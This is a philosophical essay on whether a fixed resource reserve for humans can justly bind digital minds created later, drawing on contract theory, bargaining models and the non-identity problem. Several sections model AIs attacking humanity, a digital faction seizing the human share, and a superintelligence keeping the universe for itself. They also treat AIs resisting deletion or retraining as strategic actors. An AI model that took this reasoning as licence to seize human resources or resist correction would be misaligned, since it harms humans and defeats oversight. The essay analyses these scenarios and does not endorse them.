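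If firms keep creating digital minds until each earns only what it costs to run, the number of digital minds will be proportional to the resources left for them. A larger human reserve would then reduce their number without making any of them poorer. The table compares two settlements using invented figures for well-being, where zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the one living it.

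| | 10% reserved for humans | 50% reserved for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being of each human | 90 | 100 |
| Well-being of each digital mind | 50 | 50 |
| Number of digital minds | 8.4 trillion | 4.7 trillion |
| Average well-being of all minds | 50.04 | 50.09 |
| Total well-being | 420 trillion | 234 trillion |

If only minds that exist on the day of the settlement are behind the veil, a party is almost certainly human, since there are 8 billion humans and a million digital minds. She chooses the 50% reserve, and would choose a larger one if it were offered. If a fixed stock were simply divided among these existing minds, Harsanyi's logarithmic rule would give humans 99.99%. That division would be fair to the existing digital minds but would not take into account any minds created later.

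If the parties are the minds that will exist, each is sure of existing under whichever settlement they choose. Thomas attributes this version to Rawls as well as to Harsanyi, and notes that it leads to average well-being, which ranks one person with well-being of 100 above a hundred people at 99. Here it narrowly favours the 50% reserve, because a party would have a slightly better chance of being one of the fortunate humans. It would favour a 90% reserve more strongly, since there would be even fewer digital minds. Crooked Timber's *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023) accepts the average view, and finds no way to make the veil work if the parties must also consider the infinitely many possible people who will never exist.

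The philosopher Gregory Kavka's version, which Thomas describes, avoids the infinity. Each party has an equal chance of being anyone who would exist under at least one of the options being compared, and non-existence counts as zero. A party might be one of the 3.7 trillion digital minds that exist only under the 10% reserve, so she cares about total well-being and prefers that reserve by a wide margin. She would like a reserve far below 10% even more. Raising every human's well-being from 0 to 100 adds 800 billion to the total, and digital minds could add that much with about 0.17% of the stock.

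Rusonik and Gilboa (2025), in *Population Ethics*, derive a sum of utilities without using a veil of ignorance. They ask how a planner would rank populations, given only the number of people in each position. They assume that her ranking is complete and consistent, that adding the same group to two populations never changes which she prefers, and that no difference between positions is infinitely more important than another. She must then rank populations by their total utility, with zero at the position where she thinks existing and not existing are equally good. Rusonik and Gilboa don't offer this as an argument for utilitarianism, and they think many people would find such sums reasonable only in some settings.

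The planner's choice depends heavily on where she puts that zero. If she thinks a life is worth adding only above a level of 60, each digital mind at 50 counts as a loss, and she prefers the 50% reserve after all. Some philosophers deny that anyone can compare existing with not existing. Thomas shows that under the strongest form of this denial, the parties cannot compare any two settlements with different expected populations, so the founders would have no argument from the veil.

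The second of the three answers seems best for a dispute about whether the settlement binds later minds. *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice* (Cormack 2019) starts from the claim that principles of distribution should be justifiable to everyone who will be subject to them, in present and future generations alike. This excludes minds that never exist, since they are never subject to any principles. But the founders' choice of settlement would then help determine whom they had to justify it to, and they could make that easier by choosing a settlement under which few digital minds ever existed to object.

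### A share that copying cannot enlarge

The best veil-of-ignorance argument for a fixed share concerns incentives. The parties do not know who they are, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* notes that they know general facts about economics, psychology and other sciences. They can therefore foresee how people will respond to a rule.

Under a rule that gives every mind an equal share, a mind that copies itself gains a share for the copy, mostly taken from others. Suppose two equally large families of copies hold all of the digital minds' resources. If only one family doubles its numbers, its share rises from a half to two-thirds. If both double, each family still has half, but each mind has half as much as before. Each family gets more by doubling whether or not the other does, so both keep doubling until they can barely pay for their hardware. Humans cannot multiply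 nearly that fast, and would lose about half of what they had left every year.

Parties who foresaw this, and who were sure of existing, would want at least some shares that copying could not enlarge, such as a human reserve. With logarithmic well-being and the population of year 23, a party equally likely to be anyone would think a 10% reserve about as bad as equal shares of a stock 9.5% smaller. That is a noticeable loss for a guarantee she has one chance in 1,050 of needing. But she bears it only if the reserve doesn't change the number of digital minds. If copying would otherwise continue until digital minds had barely enough resources to run, the reserve reduces their number and takes nothing from those who exist.

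The other rules would also encourage people to design minds that qualify for more resources. If the settlement gave more to minds with greater needs, designers would have a reason to build minds that need a lot. If it gave more to minds that turn resources into well-being most efficiently, designers would have a reason to build super-beneficiaries and claim resources for them. A flat percentage for humans creates no such incentive, provided that people cannot make software count as human by emulating themselves. If the law counted emulations as human and divided the reserve equally among all humans, one rich person with a million emulations could collect a million portions, and people would again compete for resources by creating more minds.

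This argument does not fully justify the founders' reserve for humans. It favours a share that stays fixed however many copies are made, but a share of 0.1% would meet that condition as well as 10% or 50%. The argument also applies to digital minds as much as to humans. Each family of copies would still gain by multiplying within the 90% not reserved for humans, so parties worried about a race to make copies would want every family to have a fixed portion to divide among its own copies. If the parties could enforce limits on copying directly, for example by requiring a bond for each new mind, they would need a human reserve mainly as a backup.

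### What a contract that nobody made can show

Suppose, though, that the founders identified assumptions everyone accepted, and that parties behind the veil would choose exactly 10%. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin denies that such a choice could bind anyone. In *The Original Position*, his 1973 essay on Rawls, he writes that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". He argues that when people actually agree in advance how to settle a dispute, their agreement is itself a reason to settle it that way, even for someone who misjudged her own interests, but that a hypothetical agreement gives no such reason.

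In one of his examples, you own a painting and on Monday, not knowing its value, you would have sold it for $100. On Tuesday you discover that it is valuable. The fact that you would have agreed on Monday plainly does not entitle a court to force you to sell it for $100 on Wednesday. A digital mind in year 23 could respond to the founders' argument in the same way. It might admit that it would have accepted a 10% reserve without knowing whether it would be human or digital, but object that it now knows and that nobody asked for its agreement.

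The founders can reasonably answer that the painting's owner may use what she learned on Tuesday, whereas happening to be digital seems the wrong sort of fact to use in choosing principles of justice. Dworkin considers this reply and poses a dilemma. If favouring one's own kind is obviously unfair, the founders can say so directly, without imagining anyone choosing in ignorance. If it is not obviously unfair, then ignorance has changed what is in the parties' interest, and a digital mind can ask why it should be held to the interests of somebody who knew less than it does.

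Dworkin still sees a use for the exercise. In another of his examples, two poker players find in the middle of a hand that the pack is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, and the other, who is about to win, refuses. The first may say, "You would have agreed to this before we started." He is pointing out that abandoning the hand is so fair and sensible that only someone with a stake in this hand would object, not holding the second player to a promise. Rawls made a similar point when he asked why an imaginary agreement should interest anyone. He answered that the conditions built into the original position, his name for the choice behind the veil, are ones that we do in fact accept, or that philosophical reflection might persuade us to accept.

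On this reading, the veil lets later minds see and judge the founders' reasons. Some of those reasons are good ones, and they support a secure minimum and shares that copying cannot enlarge. A digital mind can see that it would not want to be a human who starved because a million strangers had copied themselves. It can also see that rewarding people for making copies harms digital minds as much as humans. The calculations for year 23 gave digital minds no comparable reason to accept 10% in particular.

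Good reasons for a reserve do not settle who may impose it. The poker players could fairly abandon the hand or finish it and split the pot, but the player who first thinks of a fair solution does not gain the right to impose it and take charge of the money. Similarly, parties behind the veil might accept reserves of several different sizes, and somebody has to choose between them. The parties' imaginary agreement cannot give the founders the authority to make that choice, although it can weaken a later mind's complaint about the terms.

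Dworkin accepts that hypothetical consent can justify an act in one kind of case. A doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think the man would want a transfusion. If the man later condemns the doctor, perhaps after a religious conversion, the fact that he would have agreed at the time still counts in the doctor's favour. His will already favoured the transfusion, so he lost nothing by not being asked. A digital mind in storage on the day of the settlement could be like this patient, since the founders might know her opinions well enough to predict her answer. But a mind created ten years later had no will on that day for the founders to respect or ignore.

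### The risk that the founders ran

The founders might still object that their ignorance was real rather than imagined. They had to decide before they knew how many digital minds there would be, what those minds would be like, or whether they themselves would become software. Shulman and Bostrom's compromise between giving everything to humans and giving everything to super-beneficiaries appeals to people in this position.

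People who really don't know how things will turn out can make a real bargain. In another of Dworkin's examples, someone holds a ticket on an outsider in a horse race. Before the start, it might be in her interest to sell the ticket for twice what she paid, but it would not be fair to take it from her at that price when the horse is about to win. If she had actually sold it before the start, however, she could hardly demand it back at the finish, because she took the money when the horse might have lost.

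A human founder could make a bet of this kind about her own future. Suppose she expects to stay human with probability *p*, and otherwise to become an emulation whom the law counts as digital. With logarithmic well-being, she would want humans to hold the fraction *p* of the stock, because the numbers of humans and digital minds only add constants to her calculation. So a founder who put her chance of staying human at 10% would choose a 10% reserve. If all the founders thought this way and signed, those who later became emulations would have no good complaint about their smaller portions, because each of them had a chance of staying human.

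Most actual founders would probably put that chance much higher, and someone who is 99% sure of staying human is hardly choosing in ignorance. But even a fair bet binds only the people who made it. A digital mind created in year 10 never had a 10% chance of being human, so it bears the loss without ever having had a chance to win. The founders could give later minds that chance by drawing lots among them for portions of the reserve. This would make it fairer to hold the losers to the result, but the reserve would no longer belong only to humans.

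## What later minds and humans would agree to as bargainers

Some contract theories drop the veil of ignorance, so the parties know who they are and how strong they are, and can press their advantages. Each party cares only about her own interests, and they accept rules because everyone does better with the rules than without them. If humans and digital minds would agree to a human reserve on these terms, later minds would have a selfish reason to keep it, and the founders would not have to rely on anyone's sense of fairness.

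David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the best-known theory of this kind. Gauthier starts from each party's fallback, which is what she would have without any agreement. Cooperation produces a surplus beyond these fallbacks, and he argues that rational bargainers would make equal concessions in dividing it. When two parties divide a sum of money, each gets her fallback plus half the surplus. He also argues that it is rational to become a "constrained maximiser", someone who keeps fair agreements even when she would gain by cheating. This is because other people can partly tell what she is like, and they will cooperate only if they expect her to keep her word.

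Gauthier accepts that a morality based on bargaining protects only those who have something to offer. He says that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside it. Digital minds created after the settlement would fall outside it too, because they are unborn when it is made.

### Why people who never meet have nothing to trade

Meyer (2008) notes in *Intergenerational Justice* that people who are not alive at the same time do not cooperate or exchange goods. Distant generations cannot pay a town for building a dam that lasts two centuries, or retaliate against it for burying waste that leaks. Self-interested bargainers would therefore offer them nothing.

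In *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner describes a temptation he calls "buck passing." He imagines generations that care only about what happens during their own existence. Each can gain by imposing burdens on its successors, and can save money by not benefiting them. *A Contract on Future Generations?* argues that this is worse than the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by cheating although both would do better if neither cheated. Both prisoners would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating, but the first generation gains nothing from a practice of restraint, because nobody before it can still be persuaded to show any. Every later generation is in the same position when its turn comes, since its predecessors have already acted. The founders of a human reserve face the same temptation, because minds that do not yet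 exist would bear nearly all of the burden.

Some philosophers think that reciprocity can reach further than this. Corvino, in *Why We Need Future Generations*, defends the idea that future people can directly repay those now living, and Gentile and Sacconi (2026) find the relationship between reciprocity and justice across generations more contested than people usually assume. The dispute hardly matters for digital minds, because they might start working for or against the founders within a year of the signing. A founder who writes harsh terms for them may also have to live among them for centuries.

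### A chain of overlapping generations

Gauthier's own answer to the problem relies on the overlap between human generations. Gustaf Arrhenius's *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* (1999) illustrates how this overlap could protect people you never meet. Suppose your nephew will look after your daughter in her old age only if he has £10,000 in the bank. Your daughter knows this, so she will not spend her savings on caring for you unless you put £10,000 aside for him. If buying care yourself would cost more than that, you are better off saving the money for him. Your nephew can in a sense punish you for spending it, even if you die before he is born.

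The philosopher Joseph Heath treats cooperation between generations as a repeated game, and thinks this makes it unnecessary to assume, as Gauthier does, that people have a special disposition to keep agreements. He also rejects Gauthier's claim that Rawls's theory would lead people to invest nothing for their successors. He says that result appears only in models where generations do not overlap, and only if one ignores Rawls's refusal to apply his rule about the worst off to relations between generations.

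Pensions are Heath's best example. Retired people cannot punish workers who stop paying them, but Corvino explains that workers pay anyway because they expect the next generation to treat them as they treated their elders. In *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation*, Heath (2025) adds that only part of a pension scheme works like this. People of the same age also pool the risks of outliving their savings or investing badly. Humans could likewise insure one another out of their own wealth without asking digital minds for anything. They need cooperation between successive generations only for the part of their income that later minds would have to give up.

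Such a chain could form quickly among digital minds, because firms may replace each model with a better one every year or so. This year's model has a reason to support its obsolete predecessors if it wants next year's model to support it. Humans would be the oldest generation in the chain, and a model that let them starve would set a precedent for later models to abandon it once it became obsolete.

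A reserve for biological humans gives nothing to obsolete digital minds. Next year's model could therefore honour every promise to older digital minds and still drop the humans, without weakening any promise that this year's model relies on. To include humans in the chain of promises, the founders would have to guarantee a living to everyone whom newer minds overtake, whether human or digital. The chain also works only if each generation expects a successor. A mind that could upgrade itself indefinitely would never retire, so it would have no selfish reason to support those who had.

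Gardiner doubts that such chains rescue contract theories even among humans, partly because some harms skip a generation. If a harm has no effect for 80 years, people's children have no reason to object to it on their own account. Similarly, if a new model appeared each year, 16 models in a row would not oppose a reserve that placed no burden on digital minds for 16 years.

### When the weaker side becomes the stronger

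Overlap also means that the two sides can compare their strength more than once. Suppose that humans control nearly all the hardware at the signing, and that digital minds control it later. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers would choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over their fallbacks. If humans get *h* per cent of the stock, digital minds get the rest, and the fallbacks are *f* for humans and *g* for digital minds, they maximise

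(*h* − *f*)(100 − *h* − *g*).

The product is largest when the two gains are equal, so *h* = *f* + (100 − *f* − *g*)/2. Each side gets its fallback plus half the surplus, as in Gauthier's theory. In the table, a breakdown of talks would waste a tenth of the stock and leave the stronger side with the rest.

| | Humans' fallback | Digital minds' fallback | Humans get | Digital minds get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
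| At the signing | 90% | 0 | 95% | 5% |
| Later | 0 | 90% | 5% | 95% |

No constant share would satisfy both humans at the signing and digital minds later, because humans would refuse anything below 90% and digital minds would refuse to leave them more than 10%. If the founders have reserved 10% for humans, digital minds can raise their own share from 90% to 95% by reopening the question once they are strong. The settlement therefore holds only if reopening it would lose them more than they gain. They might face years of legal confusion or a loss of trust in every other long-term promise. Each digital mind's income would rise by only about 5.6%, which is a small gain for risking a civil war.

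The five points may also be an overestimate. Fighting would give digital minds 90%, the share they already have, so humans could reasonably doubt a threat to fight and refuse to concede. Nash's solution assumes that the fallbacks would actually follow if talks broke down. If the reserve stayed in force instead, the fallbacks would be 10% and 90%, there would be no surplus to divide, and nothing would change.

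The share each side could bargain for depends heavily on how destructive a conflict would be. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that either side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40%, and Nash's rule would give them half each. If digital minds were certain to win the same war, fighting would leave them with 80% and humans with nothing, so Nash's rule would give humans 10%, exactly the founders' reserve. A side that is certain to lose can bargain for half of what the war would destroy, so humans would get 1% if the war destroyed only 2%.

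These calculations treat all digital minds as one player, which makes the reserve look safer than it is. A faction with 1% of the digital population would hold about 0.9% of the stock, and seizing the humans' 10% would make it about 12 times as rich. Everyone else would have a reason to stop it only if they thought they might be its next target.

The coming reversal of power is dangerous in itself. Salib and Goldstein discuss the "Thucydides Trap", in which a strong state attacks a rising rival before the rival can overtake it. Founders who expect to be weak in 13 years have a similar reason to suppress digital minds while they can. Both sides might prefer a deal in which humans are generous now in return for generosity from digital minds later, but nobody can yet agree to it on behalf of the minds who would have to reciprocate.

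### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein begin with AIs that have their own goals and are strong enough to threaten humanity, but not to win easily. Under present law, these AIs are property that their owners may delete or retrain. Each side can either attack, by trying to disable the other permanently, or leave the other alone. The payoffs assigned to each outcome are illustrative.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
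|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. A treaty not to attack would not help, because after a breach there might be no court left to hear the case, or nobody left to bring it.

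Promising AIs basic protection, such as a right not to be deleted, also works badly. It makes AIs better off only by making humans worse off, so AIs would expect humans to break the promise when it became too burdensome. Humans may also be unable to promise enough. If a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans must hand over at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AIs. Humans would then have less than the 3,000 they could have had by leaving the AIs alone.

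Salib and Goldstein's solution is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A court can enforce a contract to swap computing time for a vaccine, and both sides gain from the exchange. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained more from peace than the 5,000 it could have seized by attacking. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence from human conflicts, including the finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less interfaith violence today.

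The argument works only if both sides are patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than present ones, and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. That is true only if the discount is small. If each exchange is worth 0.06% less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 5,000 in total. With any larger discount, no number of exchanges is worth as much as an attack. Trade must also have no known last round. Even then, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because neither side wants to stay peaceful if it expects the other to attack.

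Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein point out that a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, and could do her own taxes in half an hour, still saves money by paying an accountant $300 to do them. In the same way, an AI that is better than people at everything might hire them to maintain its servers, because its own computing time has more valuable uses. This works if the AI is short of chips, which people do not need to live. If it is short of energy, feeding a human uses up what it lacks, and Salib and Goldstein accept that its incentive would then be to take the world's power supply. The energy shortage is the more worrying case, because humans would probably need far more energy than digital minds.

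Salib and Goldstein would also not allow the population in the running example. They oppose giving AIs a right to reproduce, because copies that coordinate could soon outnumber humans and upset the incentives for peace. Their argument is therefore strongest in the first years after the settlement, when digital minds are few and humans still have a lot to offer them.

The argument also supports human property in general better than it supports the reserve. Every galaxy reserved for humans is one that digital minds go without, so the reserve has the same defect as the basic protections that Salib and Goldstein reject. Digital minds might keep every contract with humans and still abolish the reserve. Salib and Goldstein observe that governments rarely tax foreign companies into ruin, even though those companies cannot vote, because the trade is worth keeping. A digital majority would have the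 same reason not to tax a human mechanic out of business, but it could take a galaxy that no human was using without losing any trade.

### Whether strong AIs would need to respect human property

*On Owning Galaxies*, the sceptical essay from January 2026, describes property rights as entries in government databases that somebody must back with force. The Aztecs were rich in gold, but the Spanish were militarily stronger and took it. The essay considers it obvious that a superintelligence would keep the universe for itself rather than hand it to humans who might later replace it with another AI. If there were many such AIs, they might respect one another's property to keep the peace, but their arrangement would not include humans, just as ours does not include dogs.

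Salib and Goldstein agree that an AI that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing, and had no use for human work, would have no incentive to cooperate, and that legal rights would not change this. They think such an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful, since it must also prevent humans from destroying valuable things as they lose. The essay treats such power as the normal result of building superintelligence. Neither side can settle this disagreement by argument, because it depends on how fast AI abilities grow compared with human defences.

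The essay's point about contracts is harder for Salib and Goldstein to answer. Even an AI that obeyed property law could probably find a legal way to get people to sign everything away. In their model, trade keeps the peace because both sides gain from each exchange, but a person who cannot understand a contract has no assurance of gaining from it. Forbidding the sale of reserved shares would help, but it would also rule out some of the trade that was supposed to make humans worth keeping.

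The essay adds that even a benevolent AI would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it took over. A commenter replied that AIs might be aligned in a more modest sense, following their developers' published rules and national law, and that money might keep its value because rich people support the existing order and nobody has time to replace it. In that case humans would keep their property because of how people had built the AIs, not because the AIs had calculated that respecting it was in their interest. The essay's objection to preserving arbitrary wealth also applies more to a billionaire's shares than to a reserve held equally by all humans, which a benevolent AI might have some reason to keep.

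### From a stable bargain to a right

Suppose the sceptics are wrong, and digital minds would always lose more than they could gain by reopening the settlement. Digital minds would then have a reason to leave the 10% alone, but only the kind of reason shopkeepers have to pay a gang for protection. Rawls called this kind of settlement a *modus vivendi*. It holds only because neither side can do better, and it lasts as long as the balance of power behind it.

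Shulman and Bostrom raise this worry when they discuss how to compare the preferences of very different minds. Powerful agents may not accept terms that give every agent equal weight. Weighting agents by their bargaining power avoids this problem, but it comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'", and it offers no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable whether or not the vulnerable can bargain. They also note that some contract theories would entitle humans to a large share if humans had great power over digital minds. Founders who rely on such a theory in year 0 must also accept what it implies in year 23, when it favours the digital minds. If humans had nothing useful to offer by then, Gauthier's theory would exclude them, as it once excluded the unborn.

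Gauthier requires the bargainers' fallbacks to satisfy a version of Locke's proviso, which forbids people to better their own position by making others worse off than they would have been without them. Weikard's *Contractarian Approaches to Intergenerational Justice* distinguishes Gauthier's framework from Hobbes's on this basis. Terms that people accept under coercion give them no reason to comply after the coercion stops. Gauthier illustrates this with a story about masters who offer to stop whipping their slaves if the slaves will go on serving them willingly. Both groups would be better off, but once the whips have gone, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving.

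The proviso would change both rows of the Nash table. The founders could not count their power to switch off minds that are already running, and digital minds could not count their power to seize what humans own. Each side's fallback would be what it could achieve alone. If humans could produce 1% of total output alone in year 23, digital minds could produce 97%, and the remaining 2% depended on cooperation, humans would get 2%, which is their own 1% plus half of the gain from cooperation. This bargain is fairer, but it divides only what somebody produces. It does not settle who first owns an untouched galaxy, which is the main thing that the founders and later minds disagree about.

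The founders could make a better claim by holding back while they are strong. Suppose they take only 10% from the first day, although they could have bargained for 95%, and power passes to digital minds after 13 years. The founders would have given up 85 percentage points a year, or 1,105 in total. Later minds who inherited what that restraint had built could fairly show some restraint in return. If they left humans with 10% instead of 5%, they would give up five points a year and match the founders' total in 221 years. If the amount owed grew by more than about 0.5% a year, they would never finish returning it. A merely selfish mind would take the gift and still reopen the settlement, but one of Gauthier's constrained maximisers would not.

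Few founders would agree to keep only 10% from the start, because they would have to give the other 90% to a million digital minds the day they sign. They are much more likely to make 10% a minimum, keep nearly everything while they are strong, and rely on the minimum only once they are weak. Later minds who honored the minimum would then be reciprocating restraint that the founders never showed.

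## Whether minds that owe their existence to the settlement can complain of it

Founders who showed no restraint may still claim to have given later minds something more basic, their existence. If nobody would have made a particular digital mind under any other settlement, and she is glad to be alive, it is hard to say how the settlement has made her worse off. This is an instance of the non-identity problem, the puzzle of how an act can wrong someone who would not have existed without it and whose life is worth living. Thomas Schwartz and Robert Adams raised it in the late 1970s, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Harming Future Persons*, and Gregory Kavka and Derek Parfit developed it in the 1980s.

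In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a community that must choose between depleting and conserving its natural resources. If it depletes them, people will live slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. But a policy this large also changes who has children with whom, and when, and a different egg and sperm make a different person. *Navigating Nonidentity* (Martin 2024) assumes that after a few generations the two policies would have produced entirely different people. Those living in the depleted world therefore cannot say that conservation would have been better for them. Depletion still seems wrong, although it is hard to identify anyone it wronged.

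### How the settlement affects which minds exist

A settlement would affect digital minds in the same way. Whoever holds the resources decides which data centres to build, which firms to fund and which designs to train, so a human share of 5% would lead to different minds from a share of 10%. The share might also determine whether any later minds exist. Humans who feared losing everything might ban the creation of digital minds, and lift the ban only once the law guaranteed humans a tenth of the resources. A large reserve leaves fewer resources to run digital minds, so it increases their number only by reassuring humans like these.

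Some later minds do not owe their existence to the settlement. An emulation recorded before the settlement can be stored for centuries, unlike sperm and egg cells, which soon die, so it could start running under almost any division of resources. That mind can therefore compare its life under this settlement with the life it would have had under another.

Newly trained AIs are harder to classify. Two training runs that differ only in the order of the data might produce two individuals, or one individual with slightly different memories. Some philosophers think even a human child could have had a different genome and still been the same child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* questions this view by asking whether your father's first child with another woman could have been you. It also reports a doubt about probabilities. Before the settlement, the chance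 that anyone would build exactly this mind was tiny whatever share humans took, so a 10% reserve may not have made her existence more likely. Founders can answer that doubt if they would otherwise have banned all digital minds, but not if they merely preferred a 10% reserve to a 5% one.

### The argument that such minds have no complaint

Suppose that a firm creates a digital mind called Ruth in year 10. The argument against her runs as follows:

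1. Without the settlement, Ruth would never have existed.
2. Her life is worth living.
3. So the settlement does not leave her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
4. An act harms someone only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
5. An act that does not harm someone does not wrong her.

The founders therefore did not wrong Ruth by making the settlement, so she has no complaint against it. The third step assumes that a worthwhile life is no worse than never existing. The philosopher David Heyd denies that anyone can compare the two, but his view doesn't help Ruth, because it implies that creating someone can never make her worse off, even if her life is dreadful.

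*Rights, Virtue, and David Boonin's Defense of the Implausible Conclusion* sets out a similar argument by the philosopher David Boonin. In his example, Wilma can conceive now and have a blind child, Pebbles, or take a pill every day for two months and then conceive a sighted child, Rocks. Boonin says that conceiving Pebbles harms nobody else and that an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody, and concludes that Wilma does nothing wrong by doing so.

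The founders do not need to go that far. A total utilitarian could condemn them for choosing a settlement that produced less well-being than another would have. That would be a reason to choose different terms, but it would not give Ruth a grievance of her own.

### A child conceived to be a slave

Kavka, in *The Paradox of Future Individuals*, tests this reasoning with a harsher case. A couple sign a binding contract to conceive a child and sell him at birth to a wealthy man as a slave for $50,000. The child suffers but has a life worth living. If the couple had refused, they would have conceived at another time or not at all, so this child would not have existed. The argument applies to him exactly as it does to Ruth, so it implies that the couple did not wrong him. Kavka calls what they did "outrageous", and few people would disagree.

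Boonin thinks such reactions come from habit. People who are badly off have usually lost something through someone's act, and we forget that in these unusual cases they have not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that philosophers who have studied the problem for decades keep this difference in mind and still think the choices wrong. This reply seems right about the slave child, whose treatment looks no better once we understand why he would not otherwise exist.

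The founders can fairly object that later minds would not be slaves, since together they would hold nine-tenths of all resources. Kavka's case shows that founders cannot dismiss a complaint just because the person making it would not otherwise exist, but it does not show that a human reserve wrongs anyone.

Kavka's own explanation extends Kant's rule against using people merely as means. *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?* (Hurley and Weinberg, 2015) reports his proposal that nobody should treat rational beings, or their creation, as a means only. A variant of his case supports this. It seems harsh to say that an enslaved couple with no hope of escape wrong their child by having him, even though he will be born a slave, because they neither set the terms nor profit from them. A digital mind who copies herself in year 20 is in a similar position, since she had no part in creating the reserve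 and gets nothing from it. The founders are closer to the couple in Kavka's original case, who signed the contract, because the founders chose the terms and their own kind receives the tenth.

### Wronging someone without making her worse off

James Woodward rejects the premise that an act wrongs only the people it harms. Suppose an airline refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life, but it still violated his right not to face racial discrimination.

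Parfit replied that people can waive their rights. A surgeon who amputates an unconscious patient's arm to save her life does not violate her rights, because she would have agreed, and Parfit thought people with worthwhile lives would likewise agree to whatever brought them into existence. Hurley and Weinberg object that he infers consent from benefit alone. They imagine a plastic surgeon who operates on a sleeping woman without asking her and greatly improves her looks. Even if she likes the result, he has wronged her, because benefiting from the operation is not the same as consenting to it.

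Bostrom and Shulman recommend designing and treating AIs so that they are likely to approve of having been created. Ruth might sincerely approve and still object to the terms, just as a person can be glad to be alive and angry with her parents. Her approval would count for even less if her makers had engineered it. Parfit's surgeon had to remove the arm to save the patient. If he had also taken a kidney to sell, we would not infer that she had waived her right to keep it, even if he would have refused to operate without taking it.

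Ruth still has to say which right the founders violated. She could use the argument in *Wrongful Life* that you violate someone's right if you knowingly and avoidably put them, even by creating them, in a situation where they cannot enjoy it. If everyone has a right to an equal say in the property laws they live under, then founders who forbid any change to the reserve knowingly create minds who cannot exercise that right. This complaint is about legitimacy, not the size of the share, and it would lapse if later minds could vote to change the reserve.

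An emulation whom the founders excluded from the human share might instead complain of discrimination. She could cite the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination suggested by Shulman and Bostrom, under which two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status whatever they are made of. But Bostrom and Shulman add that equal status does not always require equal treatment, and that different rules on reproduction may be justified because digital minds are easier to copy. The founders could similarly defend the exclusion by arguing that a share open to emulations would reward them for copying themselves.

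### Duties to whoever comes to exist

Rahul Kumar thinks people can have duties to whoever occupies a certain position. We can work out what an employer owes an employee before we know who will get the job, and whoever gets it can complain if the employer doesn't meet those duties. In the same way, the founders might owe reasonable terms to "a later mind", and Ruth could complain because she is one. Kumar bases this on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

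Martin doubts such a general description can support a complaint by a particular person. She imagines planners choosing between two programmes for a painful disease. Treatment A is better but more expensive than treatment B, and different patients are eligible for each. "Future patients" in general would do better under A, but someone eligible only for B has good reason to want B. Similarly, an accurate description of Ruth's position would include the fact that she would not exist without the settlement. Katz, in *Contractualism, person-affecting wrongness and the non-identity problem*, also thinks contractualism can show that such an act is wrong without showing that it wronged a particular person.

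In another reply to Kumar, Boonin (*Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, 2019) asks who holds the right. If Pebbles holds it, Wilma gave Pebbles's interests full weight, because Pebbles could not have had a better life. The position of "Wilma's child" cannot hold it, because a position has no interests and cannot hold rights. Boonin also finds it arbitrary to say that Pebbles has a right concerning how Wilma fills that position.

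These objections are strong in Wilma's case but weaker against people who make laws. Boonin discusses an example by the philosopher Caspar Hare in which a safety official named Tess introduces new car regulations. The regulations make injuries less severe but also change how people drive, so different people have accidents. Tess seems to owe something to accident victims, whoever they turn out to be. Boonin answers that she has this duty because she agreed to it when she took the job, and that Wilma agreed to nothing similar. The founders, like Tess, took on such a job when they claimed authority to make law for whoever came later. They can hardly claim that authority over later minds as a group and then deny owing the group anything because its members were not yet known.

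The duty might still be modest. Boonin thinks Tess has to limit the harm accident victims suffer but does not have to make their lives as good as possible. By analogy, the founders would have to protect later minds from bad terms but would not have to give them the largest share available.

### Burdens that come with a gift

Seana Shiffrin questions whether harm has to be measured against how someone would otherwise have fared. If someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift and it hits you on the head, it has harmed you, even though you end up richer. She allows a rescuer to injure an unconscious person to save her from something worse, but not merely to give her a benefit. Creating someone does not rescue her from anything, so her creators may owe her compensation for the burdens of her life.

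This would help a mind who started life in debt, in pain or with barely enough hardware to run. It less clearly helps a mind who lives well on a share of the remaining 90%, because being hit by a gold bar is an injury and receiving a smaller one is not. If having less than one might have had counted as harm, every creator would harm everyone she created. To avoid this, some philosophers count creation as a harm or a wrong only if the life falls below a decent standard. On that approach, Ruth's complaint would depend on how well she lived, not on how much humans held.

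However, her creators may owe her more than a decent minimum. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that people who create an AI with human-like intelligence and emotions owe it more than they owe a human stranger, because they are responsible for its existence and for much of its character. They compare the creator to a parent, or to a god if the AI lives in a simulated world that the creator controls. They argue that the creator has to support the AI, or at least send it into the world with a fair chance of a satisfactory life. Steinbock and McClamrock (1994), in *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, similarly use a principle of parental responsibility to explain why having a child in very bad conditions can be wrong.

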